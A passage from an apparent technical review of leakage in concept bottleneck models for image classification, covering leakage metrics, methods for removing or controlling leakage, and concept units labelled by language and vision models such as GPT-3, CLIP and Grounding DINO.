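Suppose a radiologist corrects the scores for a left knee with arthritis from (0.9, 0.2) to (1, 0). Her values are more accurate than the network's, but the total falls from 1.1 to 1.0 and the prediction changes from arthritis to healthy. If she does this for every X-ray, the network will classify every knee as healthy and its accuracy will drop from 100 to 50 percent.

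### Putting a number on leakage

Most measures of leakage cover only the information a unit carries about the answer or the other concepts, because that is easier to estimate than all the information it carries about the image. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines a score for each of these two kinds of leakage.

Task leakage occurs when a unit's score Ĉ_i tells us more about the answer than the true concept C_i does, so that I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y). Their score for concept i is

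CTL_i = max(0, (I(Ĉ_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y)) / H(Y))

H(Y) is the entropy of the answer, the average number of bits needed to record it. Dividing by H(Y) puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative difference counts as zero, because it means the unit has learned its concept badly.

In the knee example, H(Y) is one bit and I(C_i; Y) is zero. We learn nothing about arthritis from a "left knee" score of 0.9, but 0.1 means the knee is healthy and 0.2 means it has arthritis. The score is 0.9 half the time, so the unit carries half a bit on average and its CTL is 0.5. The "right knee" unit carries the other half bit.

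Interconcept leakage occurs when two units tell us more about each other than their true concepts do. For concepts i and j the score is

ICL_ij = max(0, I(Ĉ_i; Ĉ_j) / √(H(Ĉ_i) H(Ĉ_j)) − I(C_i; C_j) / √(H(C_i) H(C_j)))

Interconcept leakage is zero in the knee example. "Left knee" and "right knee" already determine each other completely, so the second term is 1 and the first can't exceed it. This leakage is easier to see between concepts that should be independent, such as the three in Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial data.

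Researchers have not settled on terms for leakage. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes task leakage as I(Y; X | C) > 0, meaning that the image X helps predict the answer Y even when we know all the true concepts C. This is a property of the data, present before anyone trains a network. It means there is information that could leak, whereas Parisini and colleagues' score measures whether a particular unit has leaked it.

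Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities from a finite set of images using a nearest-neighbour method. For each image, the method finds the others with the most similar pair of values, such as two concept scores. It then counts how many images are that close on each value separately. If these counts are low, the two values are closely related and their mutual information is high.

They tested the two leakage scores on artificial data, on the CUB birds and on photographs of skin lesions. Both scores stayed close to zero for networks with hard concepts, as they should. The scores also revealed differences between networks that were equally accurate. Two networks trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes each got essentially every concept and every answer right. After a program replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one network was as accurate as its label predictor could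 be, while the other, which had higher leakage scores, fell 67 percentage points short.

Across many networks, the task leakage score correlated with this kind of shortfall on all eight datasets. The correlation ranged from 0.49 on the skin lesions to 0.84 on the 3D shapes, and was 0.72 on the birds. Interconcept leakage usually correlated less strongly. This is decent support, but the response to corrections is an imperfect measure of leakage. Parisini and colleagues point out that a poor response is a sure sign of leakage, but a network can respond well and still have it.

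Leakage, measured with the same scores, increased when joint training gave the concept loss a small weight λ. It also increased when the units could express more than the labels did, as logits can for a yes-or-no concept. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10, the networks often stopped learning the task properly.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

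A score that examines each unit separately can miss information that the units carry only together. Suppose the "left knee" unit adds a tiny amount, randomly positive or negative, to its output. The "right knee" unit adds the same amount if the knee is healthy and the opposite amount if it has arthritis. Neither output alone gives any information about arthritis, so both of Parisini and colleagues' scores would be zero, but comparing the two outputs reveals whether the knee has arthritis.

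The measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* by Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) would catch this, because it takes all the units at once:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

The first term is our remaining uncertainty about the answer when we know the true concepts. The second is what remains when we also know the network's scores. In the knee example the first is one bit and the second is zero, so the leakage is one bit.

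Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms by training two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other from the true concepts and the scores. For each classifier, they average the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct answer over the data. The difference between the two averages is the estimated leakage.

They checked this on artificial data in which they could set the amount of leakage, with 500 to 10,000 examples and either 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, but how steadily depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. A simple neural network did reasonably well until the data became noisy. A random forest, also built from decision trees, often gave nearly the same estimate whatever the true leakage was.

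Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true amount of leakage. This can happen because the second classifier has more inputs and may predict worse than the first, especially when examples are scarce. Larger datasets and less noise made the estimates steadier. The tests used no real images, so we don't know how well the method works on a dataset like CUB, where nobody knows the true amount of leakage. For now, it seems safer to use such estimates to compare similar networks, with the same classifier and data, than to read them as exact amounts.

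### A near-zero score from a network that bypasses its concepts

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the correct concepts are known exactly. A program draws fictional robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", which differ in features such as the shape of their feet. The researchers trained four kinds of concept network on a deliberately imperfect list of twelve concepts. The list named only six of the ten kinds of foot, and 40 percent of the test robots had one of the missing kinds.

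They then computed Parisini and colleagues' two scores for each network. In a separate test, they rounded some of a network's concept scores to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the network's answer about any concept, so any loss of accuracy must come from losing other information the network was using.

| Network | Task leakage (CTL) | Interconcept leakage (ICL) | Accuracy change with its own rounded answers (points) |
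|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

CEM represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and ProbCBM by a probability distribution over vectors. Both can hold extra information, so their higher leakage scores are expected. Each leakage score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The accuracy changes were measured on the robots whose concepts the researchers replaced.

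ECBM has almost no measured leakage, but that doesn't show it is the most trustworthy network in this table. It encodes the image once and uses that encoding both to detect the concepts and to predict the robot's type. Until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the type from the image encoding and not from the concepts. Because the answer doesn't pass through the concept units, there is little reason for them to carry hidden information about it.

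Both leakage scores measure only what the units contain, so they can't detect when a network bypasses the units. A low score is therefore reassuring only if we already know the network computes its answer from its concepts. The test with rounded answers does detect the problem. Once someone supplies a concept value, ECBM switches to predicting from the concepts, and its accuracy drops by 6 points even though the supplied values are its own rounded answers.

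The standard bottleneck shows the opposite mismatch, since it has some measured leakage but rounding its concept scores did not change its accuracy. Its label predictor was trained on true yes-or-no values and apparently did not use the extra information. The leakage scores measure how much extra information a label predictor could use, which may be more than it actually uses.

Skirzyński and colleagues found that models depended much more on leakage when the concept labels came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, instead of from people. A standard bottleneck trained this way lost 11.3 points when it received its own rounded answers and 14.7 when it received the true ones. Since rounding leaves the model's answers unchanged, most of the loss came from replacing the original scores. The replacement values may account for some of this loss, because the researchers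 took them from near the ends of each score's usual range.

The same thing happened with real photographs. In a single run on 25 bird species from the CUB dataset, a network trained on concept labels from CLIP identified 84.8 percent of the birds. Its accuracy fell to 44.5 percent when the researchers corrected every concept to match the human labels. The same corrections raised the accuracy of a network trained on the human labels from 39.6 to 70.6 percent.

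## Whether leaked information should be removed or kept under control

Correcting a network's concepts should make it more accurate. When it makes the network less accurate instead, one remedy is to stop the concept units from carrying extra information. But that information is often useful, so removing it may also reduce accuracy. Researchers have tried several ways to limit this loss of accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper argues for keeping some of the leaked information.

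### Passing on only yes or no

A hard bottleneck gives the label predictor only a yes or no for each concept, so it can't pass on the extra information that the decimals of a soft score can carry. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as whatever the soft scores reveal about the label beyond what the hard ones do, so by that definition a hard bottleneck can't leak.

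*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives two reasons why hard bottlenecks tend to be less accurate than soft ones. The list of concepts may leave out something that matters for the prediction. The concept encoder also scores each concept separately, so it can't represent correlations between concepts.

If glare hides the tanager's wings and they are equally likely to be black or red, the encoder gives "black wings" and "red wings" 0.5 each. A soft label predictor can learn that this pair of scores means one or the other. A hard one accepts only yes-or-no answers, so the program draws 200 random lists of answers according to the scores and averages the predictions. If it draws each concept independently, the wings will be both black and red in about a quarter of the lists, and neither in another quarter.

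Havasi and colleagues replaced this encoder with an autoregressive one, which predicts the concepts in sequence, each based on the ones before it. Once it has sampled "yes" for black wings, it can give red wings a very low probability. If a person corrects a concept, the program fixes that value, samples many complete lists of concepts, and gives more weight to lists in which the network assigns that value a high probability. Ruling out red wings therefore makes black wings more likely, even if the encoder predicts black wings first.

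The table shows their results on the CUB birds with all 112 concepts. The middle column counts only photographs for which the network got every concept right.

| Network | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive network came within a point of the best soft one. It also became more accurate when the program corrected its concepts, while the soft joint networks got worse. But the comparison isn't quite even. The soft independent network and the plain hard one have concept encoders trained towards the same goal, so leakage can't explain the 20-point gap between them in the middle column. The gap may be because the hard network went through the training data 150 times and the soft one 60 times. The hard networks' label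 predictors also had a hidden layer of 200 unnamed units, while the soft ones had a single layer of readable weights.

The gains were smaller on hospital records, where all of these networks trained for equally long. The networks had to predict a score used to warn staff that a patient may be getting worse. The autoregressive network was right 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.0 percent for the best soft one, but each of its passes through the data took seven times as long. Makonnen and colleagues point to a later design by Vandenhirtz and colleagues that models the way hard concepts vary together without predicting them slowly in sequence.

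### A side channel that people can switch off

An autoregressive encoder can't make up for concepts missing from the list. To compensate for them, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, 100 for the bird dataset, which learn whatever helps predict the answer. When they trained networks on only part of the concept list, the side channel made the hard network as accurate as a soft, jointly trained one.

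Koh and colleagues worried that a side channel could make corrections useless. A hundred yes-or-no units could encode the species directly, since eight are enough to number 200 species. In these tests, however, corrections worked about as well as in a network trained on the full list, or slightly less well when the network had only one or two groups of bird concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) nevertheless cites Havasi and colleagues for the claim that adding a side channel means losing the ability to intervene.

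The side channel also has an off switch. A small extra network estimates what the unnamed units would usually contain for a given set of concept values, and the program averages the predictions over those possibilities. The answer then depends only on the named concepts. Comparing predictions with and without the side channel gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

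This is 1 when the image X adds no information about the answer Y beyond what the concepts C contain, and 0 when the concepts contain no information about Y.

### Training a unit to drop everything else

A hard bottleneck stops hidden information from leaving a unit but doesn't remove it from the unit's internal score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* tries to remove it during training with a penalty based on the information bottleneck. For each concept unit, the penalty pushes I(Ĉ; X | C), the information the unit carries about the input beyond the concept itself, towards zero.

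For a yes-or-no concept, the method sets a target of 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the unit's value and its target, and a weight γ sets its strength. In the earlier example of the "red belly" unit, the penalty would pull the logits of 4 and 8 towards 3, which shrinks the gap between the two kinds of tanager. Training also adds random noise to each unit, which masks small differences that remain. The fixed targets also make corrections simpler, because the target is the value to copy in.

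To test the method, the researchers left some known attributes off the concept list. They then measured the share of uncertainty about those attributes that the units removed beyond what the true concepts explained. The table compares a standard bottleneck with one trained under the strongest penalty.

| Images | Leakage, standard | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, strong penalty |
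|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the concepts carry little information about the answer, so the standard network's near-perfect accuracy had to come from leakage. Hard bottlenecks scored about 24 and 30 percent on the same tasks. The paper argues that this drop in accuracy should not count against the method, which seems right if the aim is a network that uses only its named concepts.

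The method worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any of the measured leakage. According to the paper, complete removal is still difficult for varied images. The method reduced concept accuracy on the birds only slightly, from 96.3 to 95.8 percent.

A low leakage figure in this test can also be misleading. Under the weakest penalty, measured leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5 percent, but the network still identified every object's shape correctly. The units must therefore have carried information about shape, which the figure did not include because it covered only the colours of the floor and walls.

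### A vector for each concept

Concept embedding models (CEMs) let each concept carry more information. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) represented each concept by a list of numbers, or vector, with 16 numbers per concept in their bird networks. They wanted to keep the accuracy of an ordinary network even when the concept list was incomplete.

For each concept i, the network computes two vectors from the image, ĉᵢ⁺ for when the concept is true and ĉᵢ⁻ for when it is false. A scoring function reads both and gives the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is true. The label predictor then receives the mixture

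ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻

If p̂ᵢ is 0.1 but an expert can see that the concept is true, she sets p̂ᵢ to 1 and the label predictor receives ĉᵢ⁺ alone. To teach the network to respond to such corrections, the researchers made them at random during training, with a 25 percent probability for each concept.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) matched or beat ordinary networks in accuracy. On photographs of celebrities, with only six concepts for 256 classes, they were 5 percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts. Correcting their concepts also worked well. A hybrid bottleneck, which adds unnamed units next to the named ones, was about as accurate, but correcting its concepts had little effect.

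Critics object that the vectors can leak a lot of information. With 112 concepts, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while the person reading the explanation sees 112 probabilities. Leakage can persist even after someone corrects a concept. Setting "white wings" to 1 selects the vector ĉᵢ⁺, but the network computed that vector from the photograph, so two white-winged birds can still have different vectors.

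The 2022 paper contains evidence that CEMs leak information. The vectors for "has white wings" were close together for birds of the same species. The researchers also trained a CEM on 28 of the bird concepts, and a simple model could predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94 percent accuracy. CEMs tolerated a few wrong corrections, and the researchers suggested that even the wrong vector carried useful information about the answer. A vector named after white wings that also reveals the species fits the definition of leakage, though the researchers presented these results as strengths.

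*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that CEMs may be harder to interpret than standard bottlenecks for this reason. In its tests, CEMs leaked more than standard bottlenecks on MPI3D (43 percent versus 28 percent) and CIFAR-10 (27 percent versus 19 percent), but slightly less on Shapes3D.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on CEMs, now argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Labelling every photograph with a long list of concepts is expensive, and nobody can be sure in advance which concepts a task will need. An animal classifier without the concept "scales" will have trouble recognising reptiles. Having a language model suggest the concepts does not solve this, because the resulting networks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones. When the list is incomplete, the input contains information about the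 label that the concepts lack, so I(Y; X | C) is above zero. A network can use that information only if some of it bypasses the named concepts.

The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose we can divide each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction replaces and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Let R stand for all the residual parts together, and let the subscript −i mean "every concept except i". The conditions are

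- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the residual contains all the information in the image about the answer that the true concepts lack. Localization means that the replaceable part of a concept provides as much information about the answer, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true concept does given the other true concepts.

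Four equally common bird species might each have a different combination of belly colour (red or white) and wing colour (black or brown). Identifying the species then takes two bits of information. Only belly colour is on the concept list, and it supplies one bit. If the residual holds the wing colour, it supplies the other bit, so the leakage is sufficient. Localization also holds, because the belly unit still adds one bit. But if the residual holds the whole species, the belly unit adds no information and localization fails. A birdwatcher's correction to the belly colour may then not change the network's prediction.

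To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third loss to the usual task and concept losses. For each training image, the program sets every named concept to its true value, leaves the residual as it is and measures the error in the answer:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

The lowest value this loss can reach for a given residual is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the answer once we know the concepts and the residual. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training can't change the first term, so reducing the loss means increasing the second, which is the information that sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that a correction changes only the concept part and that the label predictor is flexible enough to use what it receives.

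This proof does not guarantee localization. In the example with four species, a residual that holds the whole species reduces the loss as much as one that holds only the wings. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training will favour the second because it is simpler. The true belly colour is already supplied, so the network does not need to encode it again elsewhere. In support, the paper describes an ordinary network trained with the new loss but no concept loss. The units that the program had overwritten with true concept values came to track those concepts fairly well, and the network responded to corrections.

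### Twenty-two named units and 500 without names

The main test used the CUB bird dataset with 22 concepts, drawn from seven of the 28 concept groups chosen at random. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained bottleneck, which served as the leak-free model, with a hybrid that had the same 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones. Without the new loss, a hybrid this large barely responded to corrections.

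With the new loss, the hybrid identified 73.31 percent of the birds, compared with 47.61 percent for the leak-free model. Its named units detected their concepts about as well, with a mean ROC-AUC (the ranking measure that Mahinpei and colleagues also used) of 93.65 percent, compared with 93.90 percent for the leak-free model. Correcting concepts made the hybrid more accurate, and after several corrections it did better than the leak-free model did with all 22 concepts corrected.

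Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the two models used the concepts in similar ways. Both label predictors are single layers of weights, so the models can be compared by the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the leak-free model shared 4.31 of the five. Two leak-free models that started from different random seeds shared 4.45, a difference that is not statistically significant. A hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model.

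These are strong results for accuracy and correction. The new loss turned a network that made little use of its named concepts into one that uses them. The results were similar on four other tasks, although for one set of scene photographs, three quarters of the unnamed units were also randomly switched off during training to stop the network from memorising images through them.

### What someone reading the named units would know

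The experiment gives much weaker evidence that a person reading the 22 named scores would know why the network chose a species. The accuracy figures imply that for at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid was right and the leak-free model was wrong. The unnamed units are the most likely reason. If two species have the same values for all 22 concepts, the named units can't tell them apart, so the information that distinguishes them has to come through the unnamed units.

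A unit's contribution depends on its activation as well as its weight, so the overlap in the largest weights doesn't settle this. Named scores lie between 0 and 1, so five named units with weights of 2, for example, could add at most 10 to a species' total. If 500 unnamed units each had a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 1, they would add 50, though none would be among the top five weights. The unnamed activations also have no fixed upper limit, so even one unnamed unit with a small weight could add a lot to the total.

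Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a reader can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of a leaky model, but replies that the same is true of a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts. This reply conflates explaining what makes a bird a scarlet tanager with explaining how the model reached its answer. A leak-free model with 22 concepts can't fully explain the first, but a reader can see every concept score and weight that led to its answer, even if the answer is wrong. The hybrid is right more often, but part of its calculation doesn't use named concepts.

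The paper's other reply is that partial explanations are still useful. Experts also explain their judgements only partially, and a leak-free model offers at best the same partial account of the task with far lower accuracy. This argument works well for a birdwatcher who mainly wants the right species and a way to correct mistakes. It is weaker when someone needs to rule out a bad reason for the answer, because the unnamed units could respond to the scenery behind a bird while all 22 named scores look sensible. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general. However, Koh and colleagues' experiment with changed backgrounds suggested that a strict bottleneck offers some protection.

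Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability, so the claim that leakage makes a model "uninterpretable" can't be tested. This is a fair criticism of the broad claim, but it also limits what the hybrid's good scores can show, because they come from the same imperfect measures. The paper says it uses these scores only to show that the hybrid keeps the properties people usually associate with interpretable models.

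Measuring how far the hybrid's answers depend on its unnamed units does not require a general definition of interpretability. Havasi and colleagues' method of averaging out the side channel suggests replacing the 500 activations with values typical of birds that have the same 22 concepts, then counting how many answers change. The named scores are enough to account for any answer that stays the same, but a person reading them is missing part of the reason for an answer that changes.

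## Concept units named by language and vision models

Most of the bottlenecks described so far depend on people to label the concepts in each training image, which is hardly practical for ImageNet's more than one million photographs. Since about 2023, researchers have built bottlenecks that don't need these human labels. A language model generates the concepts, and a second model, which compares images with text, estimates which photographs show them. If either model is wrong about a concept, there may be no human label to check it against.

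### From a class name to a named unit

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) start with an already trained image network, called the backbone, which turns a photograph into a list of unnamed numbers. They leave the backbone unchanged and add a concept layer and a label predictor on top.

The concepts come from GPT-3, an early large language model. For each class, a program prompts GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The answers are messy, so five filters remove unsuitable ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", GPT-3 produced 177 concepts, and 142 remained after filtering.

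| Reason for removing a concept | Removed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Too similar to a class name | 10 | "a car" |
| Too similar to another concept | 10 | "4 wheels" |
| Low CLIP scores on the training images | 7 | "legs" |
| Unit failed to learn the concept | 5 | "a wheel" |

The fourth filter measures how strongly CLIP responds to a phrase. It is supposed to remove things that don't appear in the photographs, but it removed "legs" from a dataset full of horses, dogs and deer.

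Next, CLIP turns every training image and every concept name into a vector. Multiplying an image's vector by a concept name's vector, number by number, and adding the products gives a score for how well the image matches the concept name. These scores replace human labels.

Each concept unit computes a weighted sum of the backbone's numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the unit's activations rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its concept, by maximising

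sim = Σ_i q_i³ p_i³ / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

Here q_i is the unit's activation for image i and p_i is CLIP's score, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The denominator is the product of the lengths of the two vectors of cubed values, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Cubing turns a value three standard deviations above the mean into 27 and a value one standard deviation above into 1, so the unit learns mainly to match CLIP on the most extreme images. The fifth filter removes any unit whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, a cut-off that Oikarinen and colleagues chose by hand.

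Finally, they train the label predictor with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 per class. Each concept contributes its weight times its rescaled activation, so a user can list the largest contributions to an answer. A concept with a below-average activation can also appear in the list, for example as "NOT a red face".

The loss in accuracy was small for a method that needs no concept labels. The network identified 74.3 percent of the CUB birds, compared with 76.7 percent for an ordinary network, and 72.0 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1 percent.

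Oikarinen and colleagues also had paid workers rate all 4,505 concept units in the ImageNet network, rather than a sample. In 76 percent of the ratings, the worker agreed that the unit's name matched its images, compared with 65 percent for the backbone's own units, which were labeled automatically. The workers saw only the ten images that activated each unit most strongly, yet about one rating in seven still disagreed with the name.

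Generating the ImageNet concepts a second time hardly changed the accuracy (71.9 percent), but it could change the explanation for a photograph a good deal, even when the answer stayed the same.

### Random words and random weights

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested whether the concepts have to make sense. They used CLIP to score bird photographs against attributes from GPT-3, then against phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the random ones worked as well as the GPT-3 attributes for identifying species. Results changed little with 256 phrases, but with 64 the random ones did much worse.

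Their explanation is that the CLIP vectors of random phrases are nearly perpendicular. CLIP describes an image with 512 numbers, and measuring it along 512 perpendicular directions preserves all the information in those numbers. As a check, they tried phrases with similar meanings, each made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". Large sets of these phrases did worse than random words because their directions overlap, but small sets did better.

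Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a more general version. Suppose the backbone produces just two numbers, u and v, and we give two units random weights and silly names:

- "striped teapot" = 2u + v
- "Tuesday" = u − v

A label predictor can recover u by adding the "striped teapot" and "Tuesday" scores and dividing by 3, and v by subtracting twice the "Tuesday" score from the "striped teapot" score and dividing by 3. It can therefore compute from the two scores any answer it could have computed from u and v.

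In general, let the backbone produce d numbers and let k concept units have random weights. For a linear classifier with weights w that reads the backbone directly, a classifier that reads only the random units can copy it with an average squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the backbone's numbers in any direction. The bound falls steadily as units are added and reaches zero when there are as many units as backbone numbers. The label-free ImageNet network has 4,505 concept units for a backbone with 2,048 numbers, so its concept layer has ample room to pass on everything. Only the sparse label predictor restricts what the network uses.

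High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a unit is named correctly. Accuracy depends on how much useful information the whole layer passes to the label predictor, which doesn't use the names. Swapping the names of two units would change every explanation that mentions them without changing any of the model's answers.

A bad source of concepts can still ruin accuracy. When Oikarinen and colleagues took their concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, the bird network was right only 2.2 percent of the time. The network failed because it lacked concepts rather than because its concepts were wrong, as ConceptNet had no entries for names as specific as "groove-billed ani".

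### Allowing five concepts per class

If random units work because there are so many of them, one remedy is to limit how many each class can use. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the number of effective concepts, or NEC, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1[W_ij ≠ 0]

C is the number of classes, W_ij is the weight from concept j to class i, and the bracket is 1 if that weight isn't zero and 0 otherwise. They recommend comparing networks at an NEC of 5, which is low enough for a person to check every concept behind an answer.

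The limit also makes short explanations more accurate. Many bottlenecks show users only the five largest contributions, but the concepts left out can determine the answer. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49 percent of the label-free network's answers changed, as did 81 percent of those from another design, LaBo.

Their own network, VLG-CBM, was trained for five concepts per class, and only 0.12 percent of its answers changed. It also gets its labels differently, from an object detector called Grounding DINO that searches each training photograph for the proposed concepts and draws a box around anything that matches. The concept units learn from the resulting yes-or-no labels, and some training images are crops of single boxes. A concept that never gets a box is dropped, which should remove non-visual ones such as "loud music",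 which appeared in the label-free network.

The table shows accuracy with five concepts per class.

| Images | Backbone | Random units | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB | Trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

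In the first four rows, random units fall well behind VLG-CBM, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy at this limit is a good measure of the meaning a concept layer has learned. The last row weakens that conclusion, because random units beat the label-free network by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM. The backbone had already learned to tell these 200 species apart, so even a random mixture of its outputs probably carries a lot of information about the species. Limiting the number of concepts makes an explanation easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the names are right.

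Limiting NEC can also penalise a sensible design. Yan and colleagues developed a method for choosing a short list of attributes, and 32 attributes were enough to identify 60 percent of the birds. Their label predictor uses every attribute for every class, so an NEC of 5 left it with the same five attributes for all 200 species. Its accuracy fell to 3.6 percent, far below that of random units, which could use a different set of five for each species.

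The boxes improve on a single CLIP score for the whole image because a person can look at a box and see whether it contains a hooked beak. Measured against the human labels for CUB, the detector found 97 percent of the concepts present, but on average only 72 percent of its detections were correct.

The detector searches each photograph only for the concepts that the language model listed for that photograph's class, a weakness that better detection would not fix. If "red crest" is listed only for cardinals, no other bird can get that label, and the unit can match its labels by recognising cardinals. The species-level votes in Koh and colleagues' bird labels had much the same effect. The boxes also did not make the network less dependent on scenery. VLG-CBM and an ordinary network both scored 69.8 percent on birds pasted onto new backgrounds.

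### Checking the machine labels against people's

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared these designs on datasets that already had reliable concept labels. They gave every network the same list of concepts so that differences would come from the labels, not the choice of names.

The machine labels varied widely in quality. On the birds, Grounding DINO's labels had 97 percent precision (the share of detections that were correct) and 90 percent recall (the share of true concepts it found). Srivastava and colleagues reported a much lower precision of 72 percent, though the two papers averaged their results differently. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, precision and recall were both around 55 percent. On Shapes3D, precision was 18 percent and recall was 64 percent. Precision may have been low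 there, even though a red cylinder sounds easier to recognise than a bird's bill shape, because the pictures are computer-generated and unlike anything in the detector's training data.

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They train one simple classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the network's scores for the same concepts. Concepts that are barely related to the answer should not predict it well, so if the network's scores do, they must contain something else. Repeating this for every ℓ from 1 to k gives

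LEAK = (1/(kZ)) Σ_ℓ max(0, F_units(ℓ) − F_true(ℓ))

F is the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall. Z is 1 minus the average of F_true, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose there are three concepts, the true values score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the network's units score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Z is one third, and LEAK is 0.5.

| Task | Network | Answers (F1) | Concepts (AUC) | LEAK |
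|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: is there a red pill? | Human-labelled | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA: male or female? | Human-labelled | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB: which species? | Human-labelled | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
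| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Several of these AUCs would normally be worse than guessing, so it seems safest to use them only to compare networks. The label-free network answered about as well as the human-labelled one on all three tasks, although its concepts were much worse. VLG-CBM learned fairly good concepts for birds, where its detector worked well, and poor ones elsewhere.

The LEAK score measures whether units reveal more about the answer than the true concepts would, so units that reveal less can score low and still be misnamed. VLG-CBM scored 0.06 on Shapes3D mainly because its units contained almost nothing useful, and its answers were close to guesses. On the birds, the true concepts are enough to identify the species, so units that reveal less than that count as having no leakage. The label-free network could therefore score 0.01 with units that matched their names badly.

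Debole and colleagues point out that the label-free network, LaBo and VLG-CBM did better on CUB in their original papers, with much longer lists of concepts. They also used fairly small vision models, and larger ones might label images better.

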